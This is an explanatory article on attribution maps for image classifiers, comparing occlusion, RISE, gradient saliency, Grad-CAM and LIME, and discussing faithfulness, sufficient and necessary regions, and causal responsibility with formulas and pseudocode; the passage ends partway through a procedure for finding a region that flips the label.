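# Finding the Image Regions a Classifier Uses with Random Masks and Gradient Saliency

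## Two ways to ask which part of an image a classifier used

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture, for example as "sheep" or "cow". An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of the picture by its importance to one output of the classifier. People make these maps to find out which part of a picture produced a label, often because the label is wrong.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) opens with a photograph of several sheep, one of them black. The classifier ResNet-50 gave "sheep" a probability of 26% and "cow" 17%, although the photograph contains no cow. In the attribution map for "sheep", the highest scores are on the white sheep, and in the map for "cow", they are on the black one. The "cow" label therefore seems to come from the black sheep and not from, say, the field around it. Petsiuk and colleagues add that the confusion is "potentially"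 due to a shortage of black sheep in the training data. The map is no evidence for this explanation, because it shows only which part of the photograph the network used, not how the network came to treat a black fleece as a sign of a cow.

Attribution maps, often called saliency maps, come from two families of methods. Occlusion hides part of the image and measures how the output changes. Gradient saliency leaves the image unchanged and uses the network's gradients to compute how sensitive the output is to each part. Both are still widely used. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) counts saliency maps among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers, but lists noise, instability and limited faithfulness among their faults.

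### From pixels to a score

To a classifier, a picture is a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. From these the classifier computes one raw score for every class it knows, the logit. A classifier that has to choose a single label usually turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If S_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

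P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum runs over all classes, so that the probabilities add up to one. (Some networks rate each class separately instead. In a second photograph from the RISE paper, of two birds, "bird" scores 100% and "person" 39%.)

The choice between logit and probability matters because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose a classifier has only two classes and gives a picture a logit of 2 for "sheep" and 1 for "cow", which makes the probabilities 73% and 27%. If hiding the white sheep lowers the "sheep" logit to 0 and leaves the "cow" logit at 1, the probability of "cow" rises to 73%, though the evidence for a cow has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason when searching for images that maximise a class.

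ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. A filter is a small grid of learned weights that responds strongly wherever a certain pattern occurs. Its responses at all positions form a feature map, the grid of activations that one channel of a layer produces for an image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first layer has 96 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. These filters produce 96 feature maps, and the network reduces each to 55 × 55 by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The top convolutional layer produces 256 maps of 6 × 6, which the last layers combine into logits. Low layers respond to corners and patches of colour, while higher layers respond to dog faces or whole keyboards. One map near the top responded to grass in the background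 rather than to the objects in front of it.

Each cell of a feature map corresponds to a block of the image, so the map roughly preserves location. With a 6 × 6 grid, the blocks are about 37 pixels wide, which is too coarse to separate an eye from a nose in most photographs.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The common ViT-B/16 model splits a 224 × 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches and adds one token that gathers information about the whole image. Hiding pixels works on a transformer just as it does on a convolutional network, but a method that uses feature maps needs some adaptation.

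The gradient is the list of derivatives of one output with respect to many inputs. For a class score (logit) and an image, it has one number per colour value, which gives the rate at which the logit would rise or fall if that value increased very slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the network's weights and then adjusts them, whereas the weights stay fixed when computing an attribution map.

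### Hiding a region and measuring a slope

Occlusion means covering a region of the image with a fill, such as grey or black, and comparing the classifier's outputs before and after. A large fall in the logit suggests that the region mattered. The predicted label may also change, which is called a flip. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a visual cue as evidence for a class whenever removing it lowers the logit, whether or not the label changes.

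Gradient saliency instead measures how the classifier's score would respond to a tiny change in a given part of the image. It computes the slope of the score at the unmasked image.

The two questions can have different correct answers even when the score is just a weighted sum of pixel values, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The gradient at pixel i is its weight, wᵢ, while blacking the pixel out (setting xᵢ to zero) lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 5 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 10. Measured by gradient, the first pixel is five times as important as the second, but blacking it out doesn't change the score, whereas blacking out the second lowers the score by 10.

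Real networks are far from linear, so the gap between the two methods can widen. Simonyan and colleagues justify their maps by approximating the network with a weighted sum that matches it for images very close to the original. A photograph with its middle third painted grey is far from the original, so the gradient may poorly predict how the score would change. Occlusion measures this large change directly, but the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data, and the grey area may itself affect the score.

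Occlusion needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so this "black-box" method can be used on a model behind a web service. However, it takes more computation than gradient saliency. A 64-pixel square that moves across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 has 441 positions, and each requires a full run of the network. Gradient saliency takes one forward and one backward pass, but it requires access to the network's internals.

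### The two families from 2013 to 2018

Researchers first applied both approaches to large image classifiers within weeks of each other. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network was finding the object in a picture or using the surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered that probability and changed the label to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top layer responded to the lettering, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. So the region that produces the strongest activity inside the network may not be the one that most affects the label. Zeiler and Fergus concluded from only three pictures that the model was locating objects.

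Simonyan and colleagues followed in December with maps of the gradient at each pixel, and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010. They expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the localisation contest for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs used to train many classifiers. Their error with five guesses per picture was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on boxes drawn by people.

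Gradients at single pixels tend to look speckled. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, December 2015) moved the calculation up to the last convolutional layer. Its method, class activation mapping (CAM), adds up that layer's feature maps, each weighted by how much it counts towards the class. The resulting maps are smooth and specific to a class. For one building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below. CAM only works if the network averages each feature map to a single number and feeds those averages straight to its output layer. For most networks that meant removing layers and retraining, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

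*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, October 2016) removed this restriction by taking the weights from average gradients, so the method runs on existing convolutional networks without retraining. In the paper's opening picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as very similar to an occlusion map that takes orders of magnitude more computation. Over 2,510 images, however, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps and occlusion maps averaged only 0.254, where 1 means the same ordering of regions and 0 means no relation. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a success, and it did beat the 0.168 of guided backpropagation, an earlier gradient method. But the correlation is weak and gives little reason to treat a Grad-CAM map as a faster substitute for an occlusion map.

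RISE (June 2018) updated the hiding approach by replacing the single moving square with thousands of random masks, each covering many parts of the image at once. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for the masked image. This is the standard version of random-mask attribution.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

In the localisation contests, a map scored well if it fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object, so researchers came to take a neat outline of the object as the sign of a good map. Petsiuk and colleagues explain that this standard can reward the wrong map. If a classifier labels a picture "car" because of the road, a map that marks the car scores higher than one that correctly marks the road.

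Classifiers use image backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone were roughly 40–50% accurate, where guessing would give 11%. This shows that backgrounds carry usable information, but not that ordinary classifiers use it. To test that, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from its own class and then onto one from a random class. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the second set. Both sets of pictures were cut and pasted, so clumsy edges are unlikely to explain the drop. Networks trained on the nine-class photographs labelled about 35% of images correctly in the original but incorrectly once the object was on a random background.

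More recent models still have this problem, though its size is harder to measure. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and found that it recognised a water ouzel, a river bird, by the water. When they used an image-editing model to give objects from 33 classes new backgrounds, accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The edited pictures may also differ from photographs in other ways, so the new backgrounds may not explain the whole drop. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet by where the attribution map fell and attributed only 9.1% of them to the background, though this figure depends on how accurate the maps are.

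A map that looks wrong can thus be right about what the classifier used. *Corner Cases* (2025) shows a ResNet-50 labelling a small stick insect in an outdoor scene as a whiptail, a kind of lizard, with a Grad-CAM map that highlights parts of the scenery. The map matches the insect's outline poorly, but it plausibly explains the error. The revealing region can also lie within the subject of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement supports the suspicion that the network had used gender, but it is weaker evidence that the network relied on hair and faces in particular.

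Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what drives the model's output, whether or not the map looks sensible to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, uses a strict definition in which the map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. By this definition, a neat outline of a cow leaves out a region if the network also used the grass, and includes too much if the network used only the head.

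Plausible maps are easy to produce. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, includes a control that uses no classifier and only subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one. This leaves small spots that stand out from the surrounding tissue, which is roughly what a viewer might hope to see marked.

Even a faithful map shows only which parts of one image the classifier used. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on a red patch in its training photographs and then labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow. A map of that sheep cannot mark the patch, which is not in the image. A few reassuring maps are also poor grounds for trusting a classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) warns that maps for some images may look valid even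 when the model relies on a misleading cue, because not every image contains the cue.

Some researchers now routinely test their maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) states that a plausible-looking map does not establish what the network uses, and then deletes pixels from 200 test images in the order that Grad-CAM ranks them. The predicted class's probability fell about 2.6 times as fast as it did under random deletion. Random deletion is a weak baseline, though. If the hand is usually near the middle of the frame, a map that highlights the middle of every image might also beat it, even though making that map doesn't involve the network.

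## Deciding what it means for a model to use a region

Saying that a classifier "used" a region can mean at least four things, and a map that is accurate for one meaning may be wrong for another. In the formulas below, x is the image and R is a region of it.

A region is necessary if hiding it changes the predicted label:

label(x with R hidden) ≠ label(x)

It is sufficient if the label stays the same when nothing else is visible:

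label(x with only R visible) = label(x)

The whole image is always sufficient, so researchers look for minimal sufficient regions, which contain no smaller sufficient region. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) uses a photograph of a seal to compare sufficient regions with regions whose removal makes the classifier lose confidence. A few fragments, including parts of the face with whiskers, were enough for the classifier to label the image "seal" with over 90% confidence, although a person would struggle to recognise what was left. The region that had to be removed was much larger, because it had to include nearly all the evidence for a seal.

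A third claim is that the region contributes on average over many maskings. If random masks hide different parts of the image and S is the score for the class, the average contribution of R is

D(R) = mean of S when R is visible − mean of S when R is hidden

The fourth claim is that the score is locally sensitive to the region, meaning that the slope at the unmasked image is not zero for some pixel i in R:

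∂S/∂xᵢ ≠ 0

Many methods multiply this slope by the pixel's value. The result, called gradient times input, estimates how far the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant.

The first three claims depend on the fill, since a region may be necessary when it is replaced with black but not when it is blurred. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a feature is by trying many replacement values for it and counting how often the output changes.

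### A fall in score without a flip

Necessity and sufficiency concern the label, while average contribution and local sensitivity concern the score. The label changes only when another class overtakes the leader, so what matters for a flip is the margin between the top logit and the runner-up:

margin = S_c − max S_k, over all classes k other than c

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a picture a logit of 10 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", which makes the probability of "dog" 99.97%. Hiding the dog's head lowers the "dog" logit to 5. The margin between the logits shrinks from 8 to 3, but the probability of "dog" is still 95%, so the label doesn't change. In another picture, where the logits are 2.1 for "dog" and 2.0 for "cat", hiding a region that lowers the "dog" logit by only 0.2 changes the label. Whether a region is necessary for the label therefore depends on the original margin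 as well as on how much evidence the region carries.

The same gap appears with sufficient regions. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, describe a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels kept that label on its own, but with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest score when the total is split among a thousand classes. A larger set was both sufficient and necessary. Alone it scored 0.757, more than the full photograph, and hiding it changed the label to "toilet seat". The set needed to match the original confidence of 0.6 covered 82% of the image. Checking only whether each set keeps the label would rate all three equally.

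Some definitions therefore set a minimum score. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) accept a set of patches if the class keeps at least 90% of the probability it had for the full image. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) point out that this rule doesn't require the class to have the highest score. If the class scores 0.30 on the full image, a set of patches on which it scores 0.27 passes even when another class scores 0.40.

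### Three toy models

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, each coded as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. C never affects the classifier's score. The original image shows all three, and random masks keep each one with probability 1/2. The table gives the scores for A, B and C, in that order, under three models.

| Score | Gradient times input | Hiding one region | Random-mask difference | Fall when A and B are both hidden |
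|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A + B | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 4 |
| min(1, A + B) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| A × B | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |

For 3A + B, the slope with respect to A is 3, and hiding A lowers the score from 4 to 1. Under random masks B is visible half the time, so the mean score is 3.5 when A is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, again a difference of 3. RISE reports the mean when a region is visible without subtracting the mean when it is hidden, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes. Its scores here would be 3.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 2 for C. This ranks the regions correctly, but C is irrelevant and still gets a 2, so a positive value in a raw RISE map does not show that the region matters.

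The score min(1, A + B) stands for redundant evidence, such as a dog whose face and body would each be enough. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this case to show that gradients and single occlusions share a blind spot. With A and B both visible, the sum is 2 and the score has already reached its ceiling of 1. Neither a tiny change to A nor hiding it altogether has any effect. Both methods give A and B the same zero as C, although hiding A and B together removes the whole score. Random masks escape the problem because they sometimes hide B, and then A decides the outcome. The mean score is 1 when A is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. (The size of this difference depends on the keep probability.)

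When the score is A × B, the classifier needs both regions, as when it needs both a wheel and a handlebar to answer "bicycle". Hiding either region removes the whole score, so gradients and single occlusions give each region full credit, and the two credits add up to twice the score. Under random masks, A gets a credit of 0.5 because it raises the score only when B is visible, which is half the time.

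So the three measures agree when evidence adds up, but differ when it is redundant or jointly needed. The random-mask difference is 0.5 for A in both of the last two models, so a map of this difference can't show whether A is redundant or indispensable. Hiding A alone distinguishes the two cases, with a fall of 0 when A is redundant and 1 when it is indispensable. Hiding both regions then distinguishes redundant evidence from irrelevant evidence.

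When regions interact, a formula that gives each region one score cannot make the scores add up to the fall from hiding the regions together for every set of regions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that single occlusion and four gradient-based methods meet this standard for sets of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five give the same answer. The random-mask differences add up correctly in the toy models above, but for a product of three regions they are 0.25 each, for a total of 0.75, while hiding all three causes a fall of 1.

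Even a single formula can divide credit for the same interaction differently, depending on the starting point. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Ancona and colleagues studied, averages the gradient while the input moves from a chosen starting point to its actual value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply it to A × B. If both regions start at 0, each gets half the credit. If A starts at its actual value of 1 and B starts at 0, B gets all the credit. They call this disagreement without error, because the second calculation measures what B adds when A is already present.

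Real networks show signs of the same effects. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps of a picture of a zero for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Integrated Gradients marked the empty middle of the digit, but single-pixel occlusion did not. When they deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them, the occlusion map's pixels changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 deletions those of Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They interpret this to mean that no single background pixel matters much, but many together do. This is only one picture, but the result fits the redundant toy model well.

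Jiang and colleagues looked for redundancy on a larger scale. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept 90% of the original confidence. They found about 7 to 13 such sets per image, depending on the network, with roughly 6 to 9 patches in each. The sets can overlap, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Still, a single heatmap cannot show them as alternatives.

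They then removed patches from these sets and counted the smaller sets that still gave at least half the original confidence. Swin-T, a transformer, had an average of 7,268 per image, compared with 569 for a ResNet-50 trained with modern data augmentation. In networks like Swin-T, removing patches tends to lower the confidence gradually, much as in 3A + B. The ResNet-50 behaves more as if any one of several small combinations of patches were enough, but confidence falls quickly when a combination loses a patch. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to how the networks normalise their activations, not to the transformer's attention mechanism. A method that works well on one network may therefore do worse on another because the second combines its evidence differently.

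### Causes in occluded images

Theories of causation have to deal with redundancy too. By the simplest test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and one match is enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so by this test neither caused the fire.

Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality fixes the test. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives three conditions for a set of facts to be a cause of an outcome. First, the facts and the outcome both occurred. Second, changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values. Third, no smaller set of those facts meets the first two conditions. The cause of the fire is then the two matches together, because both would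 have to change to prevent it. For min(1, A + B), the cause is likewise the pair A and B.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use an earlier version of the definition, which allows a single pixel to be a cause. Pixel p is a cause of the label if there is a set W of other pixels such that:

- hiding W, or any part of it, leaves the label unchanged
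- hiding W and p together changes the label

The degree of responsibility of p is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of pixels in the smallest such W. If changing p alone flips the label, k is 0 and p has responsibility 1. A pixel that is not a cause has responsibility 0. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, introduced this measure and illustrates it with elections. In a 6–5 vote, each supporter of the winner is decisive and has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

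Suppose the toy classifier keeps its label as long as the score is at least 1. In min(1, A + B), hiding A flips the label only if B is also hidden, so A's responsibility is 1/2. In A × B, hiding A alone flips the label, so its responsibility is 1. Responsibility therefore distinguishes two models with the same random-mask difference. But it depends only on the label, so it doesn't measure how much each region adds to the score. In 3A + B with the same threshold, A and B both have responsibility 1/2, even though A adds three times as much. If the threshold rises to 2, A's responsibility becomes 1 and B's drops to 0, although the score is computed the same way.

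Computing exact responsibilities would require testing every subset of pixels, which is infeasible for a photograph. Chockler and colleagues approximate them by splitting the image into four blocks, testing combinations of hidden blocks, and subdividing the blocks that matter. They repeat this with different random splits and average the results. Finally, they add pixels to a blank image, most responsible first, until the classifier gives the original label again. These pixels form a sufficient set, though not necessarily the smallest one. The method assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible blocks. They found that this held in their experiments, but it isn't guaranteed. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds on the same definitions for medical images.

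Kelly and Chockler show that a region that is sufficient for a label when everything else is hidden may not stay sufficient when more of the picture is visible. ResNet-50 classified a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug as "ladybug", but when another 10 or 20 pixels from the same photograph were added, it classified the result as "newt". It classified the complete photograph as "ladybug" again.

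Because real classifiers can lose a label as more of the image appears, searches for a sufficient region and a necessary one may also end in different parts of the image. If showing more of the image never made a classifier lose a label, every sufficient region would overlap every necessary one, because hiding a necessary region that didn't overlap would leave the sufficient one fully visible, and the classifier would keep the label.

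### Small pixel sets that keep a confident label

Minimal sufficient regions might look like ideal attribution maps, since they contain nothing superfluous and anyone can check them by running the model. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that they often mean nothing to people. Their definition asks for a minimal set of pixels R that keeps the probability of the class above a threshold τ:

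P_c(x with only R visible) ≥ τ

To find one, they hid pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the confidence least. They used CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. With τ at 99%, the average set covered less than 5% of the image, or about 50 scattered pixels. A small ResNet was 92.5% accurate when given only the top 5% of pixels, the same as on full images, and its confidence was slightly higher. Four people who labeled 100 such images averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

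On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used gradients to hide many pixels at a time. Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels clustered near the borders. They were mostly on the plate's outline and the table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network confidently classifies an image from pixels with no meaningful content.

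The experiments establish that these pixels are sufficient, given the fill, but not that the network relies on them when it classifies the whole picture. There are so many ways to choose fifty pixels from a thousand that a search optimising for confidence may find a combination that triggers the label on a blank background but contributes little in the full photograph. The location of the pixels also depends on the search. On CIFAR-10, a second algorithm found sets in different places, and for one network a cluster along the bottom edge came from the way the first algorithm broke ties. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own masks, which mark features that suffice for the prediction, not all the features that contributed to it.

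Carter and colleagues also argue that the pixels carry real information. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image, and these reached about 92.5% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. Networks trained on a random 5% reached only about 50%. However, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the class. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right, and the mask always covers the object, a new network can learn to answer from the mask's position. Carter and colleagues selected pixels using a network that had already predicted a class, so the pixels' positions may encode that prediction. Random positions cannot encode it, so they are a poor control for this problem. The retraining result therefore probably overstates how much information the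 pixel values contain.

Sufficient regions can be small even when their pixels aren't scattered. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) looked for the smallest single patch that a network could still classify. These patches were small and usually unrecognisable to people, and shrinking them slightly made the network's recognition fail abruptly.

Different networks also need different pixels. When Carter and colleagues gave the pixels selected for one ResNet-18 to a second, separately trained ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. Kelly and colleagues later compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using pixel sets that only had to preserve the label. Average set size ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt to 25% for an Inception model. Sets from the best networks of each type had an average overlap of only 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical sets.

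It is unclear what a small sufficient set implies about a network. Kelly and colleagues suggest that it may be a symptom of overfitting, but also that it reflects how well the network handles mostly blank images, which would be a strength. The two studies also disagree about misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for these than for correctly classified images, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors. Kelly and colleagues found larger ones, by an average of 2.6% of the image area. The studies used different photographs, networks, search methods and confidence rules, any of which might explain the disagreement. For now, an unusually small sufficient set is not reliable evidence that the label is wrong.

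## Running a random-mask occlusion test

An occlusion test needs an image, a class to explain, a fill for the hidden pixels and a classifier that returns scores. The simplest version to program slides a square across the image. With random masks, most of the work is in generating the masks.

### The sliding window

For a 224 × 224-pixel image, a 64-pixel square and steps of 8 pixels, the procedure is:

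1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the score of the class.
2. Put the square in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill, run the classifier again and record the score and the top label.
3. Move the square by 8 pixels and repeat, row by row, until it reaches the bottom right corner.
4. Give each pixel the average fall in score over all the positions at which the square covered it.

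The square fits in (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions along each side, so the test takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs, plus one on the original image. Step 4 uses an average because the square covers a pixel near the middle at 64 positions but a corner pixel at only one. Zeiler and Fergus also drew a second map from the same runs, which gives the top label at each position and so shows where the square causes a flip.

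A smaller square gives a finer map but needs more runs. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) give the number of runs as 1 + (L/w)² for an image of side L and squares of side w that don't overlap. With 16-pixel squares, that is 197 runs for a 224-pixel image and 262,145 for an 8,192-pixel one. No choice of w lets the test detect redundant evidence in two distant places.

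### RISE

RISE defines the importance of a pixel as the average score of the class over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. Let x be the image, M a random mask with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one, and x ⊙ M the image multiplied by the mask, which turns the hidden pixels black. If S is the class score, the importance of pixel i is

aᵢ = E[S(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1]

To compute this average directly, a program would have to draw masks separately for each pixel. A short derivation shows that one set of masks is enough. Written as a sum over all possible masks m, the definition is

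aᵢ = Σₘ S(x ⊙ m) · P(M = m | Mᵢ = 1)

A mask that hides pixel i has probability zero under the condition. A mask that shows it has its ordinary probability divided by p, the keep probability, which is the chance that the mask leaves a given place visible. Multiplying by mᵢ, which is 0 or 1, covers both cases:

P(M = m | Mᵢ = 1) = mᵢ · P(M = m) / p

Substituting this into the sum gives

aᵢ = E[S(x ⊙ M) · Mᵢ] / p

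Nobody can run every mask, so RISE draws N of them and estimates the expectation by an average:

aᵢ ≈ (1/(N·p)) · Σₙ S(x ⊙ M⁽ⁿ⁾) · Mᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾

Suppose four masks with p = 1/2 produce scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and a pixel is visible only in the first two. Its importance is (0.8 + 0.6)/(4 × 0.5) = 0.7, the mean of the two scores. A pixel visible only in the last two gets 0.2.

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a random 7 × 7 grid and enlarging it, so that each cell becomes a block about 32 pixels wide. They give two reasons for not randomizing every pixel separately. Scattered single-pixel changes can swing a network's score in ways that have little to do with the content of the picture. A 224 × 224 image also has 2^50,176 possible pixel masks, compared with 2^49 for the grid, and a larger space of masks needs more samples for a good estimate.

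Bilinear interpolation enlarges each mask by blending neighbouring cells into each other. This avoids sharp edges in the masked image and makes the final map smooth. It also produces mask values between 0 and 1, so some pixels are dimmed rather than hidden. For these pixels, the formula gives an average weighted by how visible the pixel was in each run, not an exact conditional expectation.

The last step is a random shift. The program enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 pixels, one cell more than the image needs in each direction, and cuts out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset. Without the shift, the cells would always cover the same blocks of the image. In outline, the whole algorithm is:

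```
total = 224 × 224 array of zeros
repeat N times:
    grid = 7 × 7 array; each cell is 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
    big  = grid enlarged to 256 × 256 by bilinear interpolation
    dx, dy = random whole numbers from 0 to 32
    mask = the 224 × 224 window of big that starts at (dx, dy)
    s = class score for image × mask
    total = total + s × mask
map = total / (N × p)
```

Petsiuk and colleagues set p to 1/2 and used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet-50. That is 9 to 18 times as many runs as the sliding window needs. Some of their maps still contained background noise, partly from sampling error. Their published code includes versions for the neural network libraries Keras and PyTorch.

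The classifier returns a score for every class on each run, so a program that stores all the scores can make maps for both "sheep" and "cow" from the same masks. It can also compute the mean score when each pixel is hidden and subtract it from the pixel's raw RISE value. This gives the average contribution D defined earlier and removes the positive values that raw RISE gives to irrelevant regions. Danese and colleagues use this difference as one component of their own maps.

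### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also runs the classifier on randomly masked images, but then fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for text and tables as well as images. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the standard software does with an image:

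1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. There are typically about 100.
2. Make 1,000 masked copies. In each, keep every superpixel with probability 1/2 and paint the others in their own mean colour.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the class score.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger when more of the original is visible.
5. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible.
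6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The fit in step 5 chooses an intercept β₀ and one coefficient βⱼ per superpixel to minimise

Σₙ πₙ · (Sₙ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ · zₙⱼ)²

where Sₙ is the score of copy n, πₙ is its weight, and zₙⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible in it and 0 otherwise. (The software adds a small penalty on large coefficients.)

The weights are meant to make the linear model local (accurate for images close to the original). With the default settings, the weight is 0.98 for a copy with 10% of its superpixels hidden and 0.02 for one with 90% hidden. But when each of 100 superpixels has an even chance of being hidden, about 95% of the copies have between 40 and 60 hidden, with weights from 0.67 down to 0.34. LIME therefore relies almost entirely on images that are about half masked, much as RISE does.

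The two methods are closer than their descriptions suggest. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that when the weights are all equal and the number of copies is large, the coefficient of superpixel j approaches

βⱼ = 2 · (E[S | zⱼ = 1] − E[S])

The first expectation is the superpixel's RISE score. Each superpixel is visible half the time, so E[S] is midway between the mean score when it is visible and the mean when it is hidden. The formula for LIME's coefficient then reduces to the difference between those two means, which is the average contribution D. RISE and LIME would rank the regions identically on the same masks, so differences between their maps come mostly from the shape of the regions, the fill, the weights and chance.

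LIME splits credit for joint evidence in the same way. Garreau and Mardaoui tested it on a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a certain shape is bright. When the shape was spread over k superpixels, each received about 1/2^(k−1), so three superpixels got about 0.25 each. This matches the random-mask differences for a product of three regions.

Superpixels follow the borders of objects better than a grid does, but they are fixed in advance, so the map cannot separate parts of the same superpixel. For example, a superpixel that contains both an ear and the wall behind it gets a single coefficient. The default fill paints a superpixel in its mean colour, which may change it very little because superpixels are fairly uniform in colour. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula then gives it a coefficient near zero even if it matters for the prediction.

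Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of their method. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image, no linear model will describe it faithfully, though a program can measure how well the linear model fits the masked runs and report that with the map. The method also cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere and no superpixel's presence or absence accounts for the label. This second limit also applies to RISE and the sliding window.

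### From a map to a region that flips the label

A map ranks regions but doesn't say how many of them the label depends on. To find out, hide them in order:

1. Divide the image into regions, such as a 14 × 14 grid, and rank them by their mean value in the map.
2. Hide the top region and run the classifier. Keep hiding the next one until the label changes.
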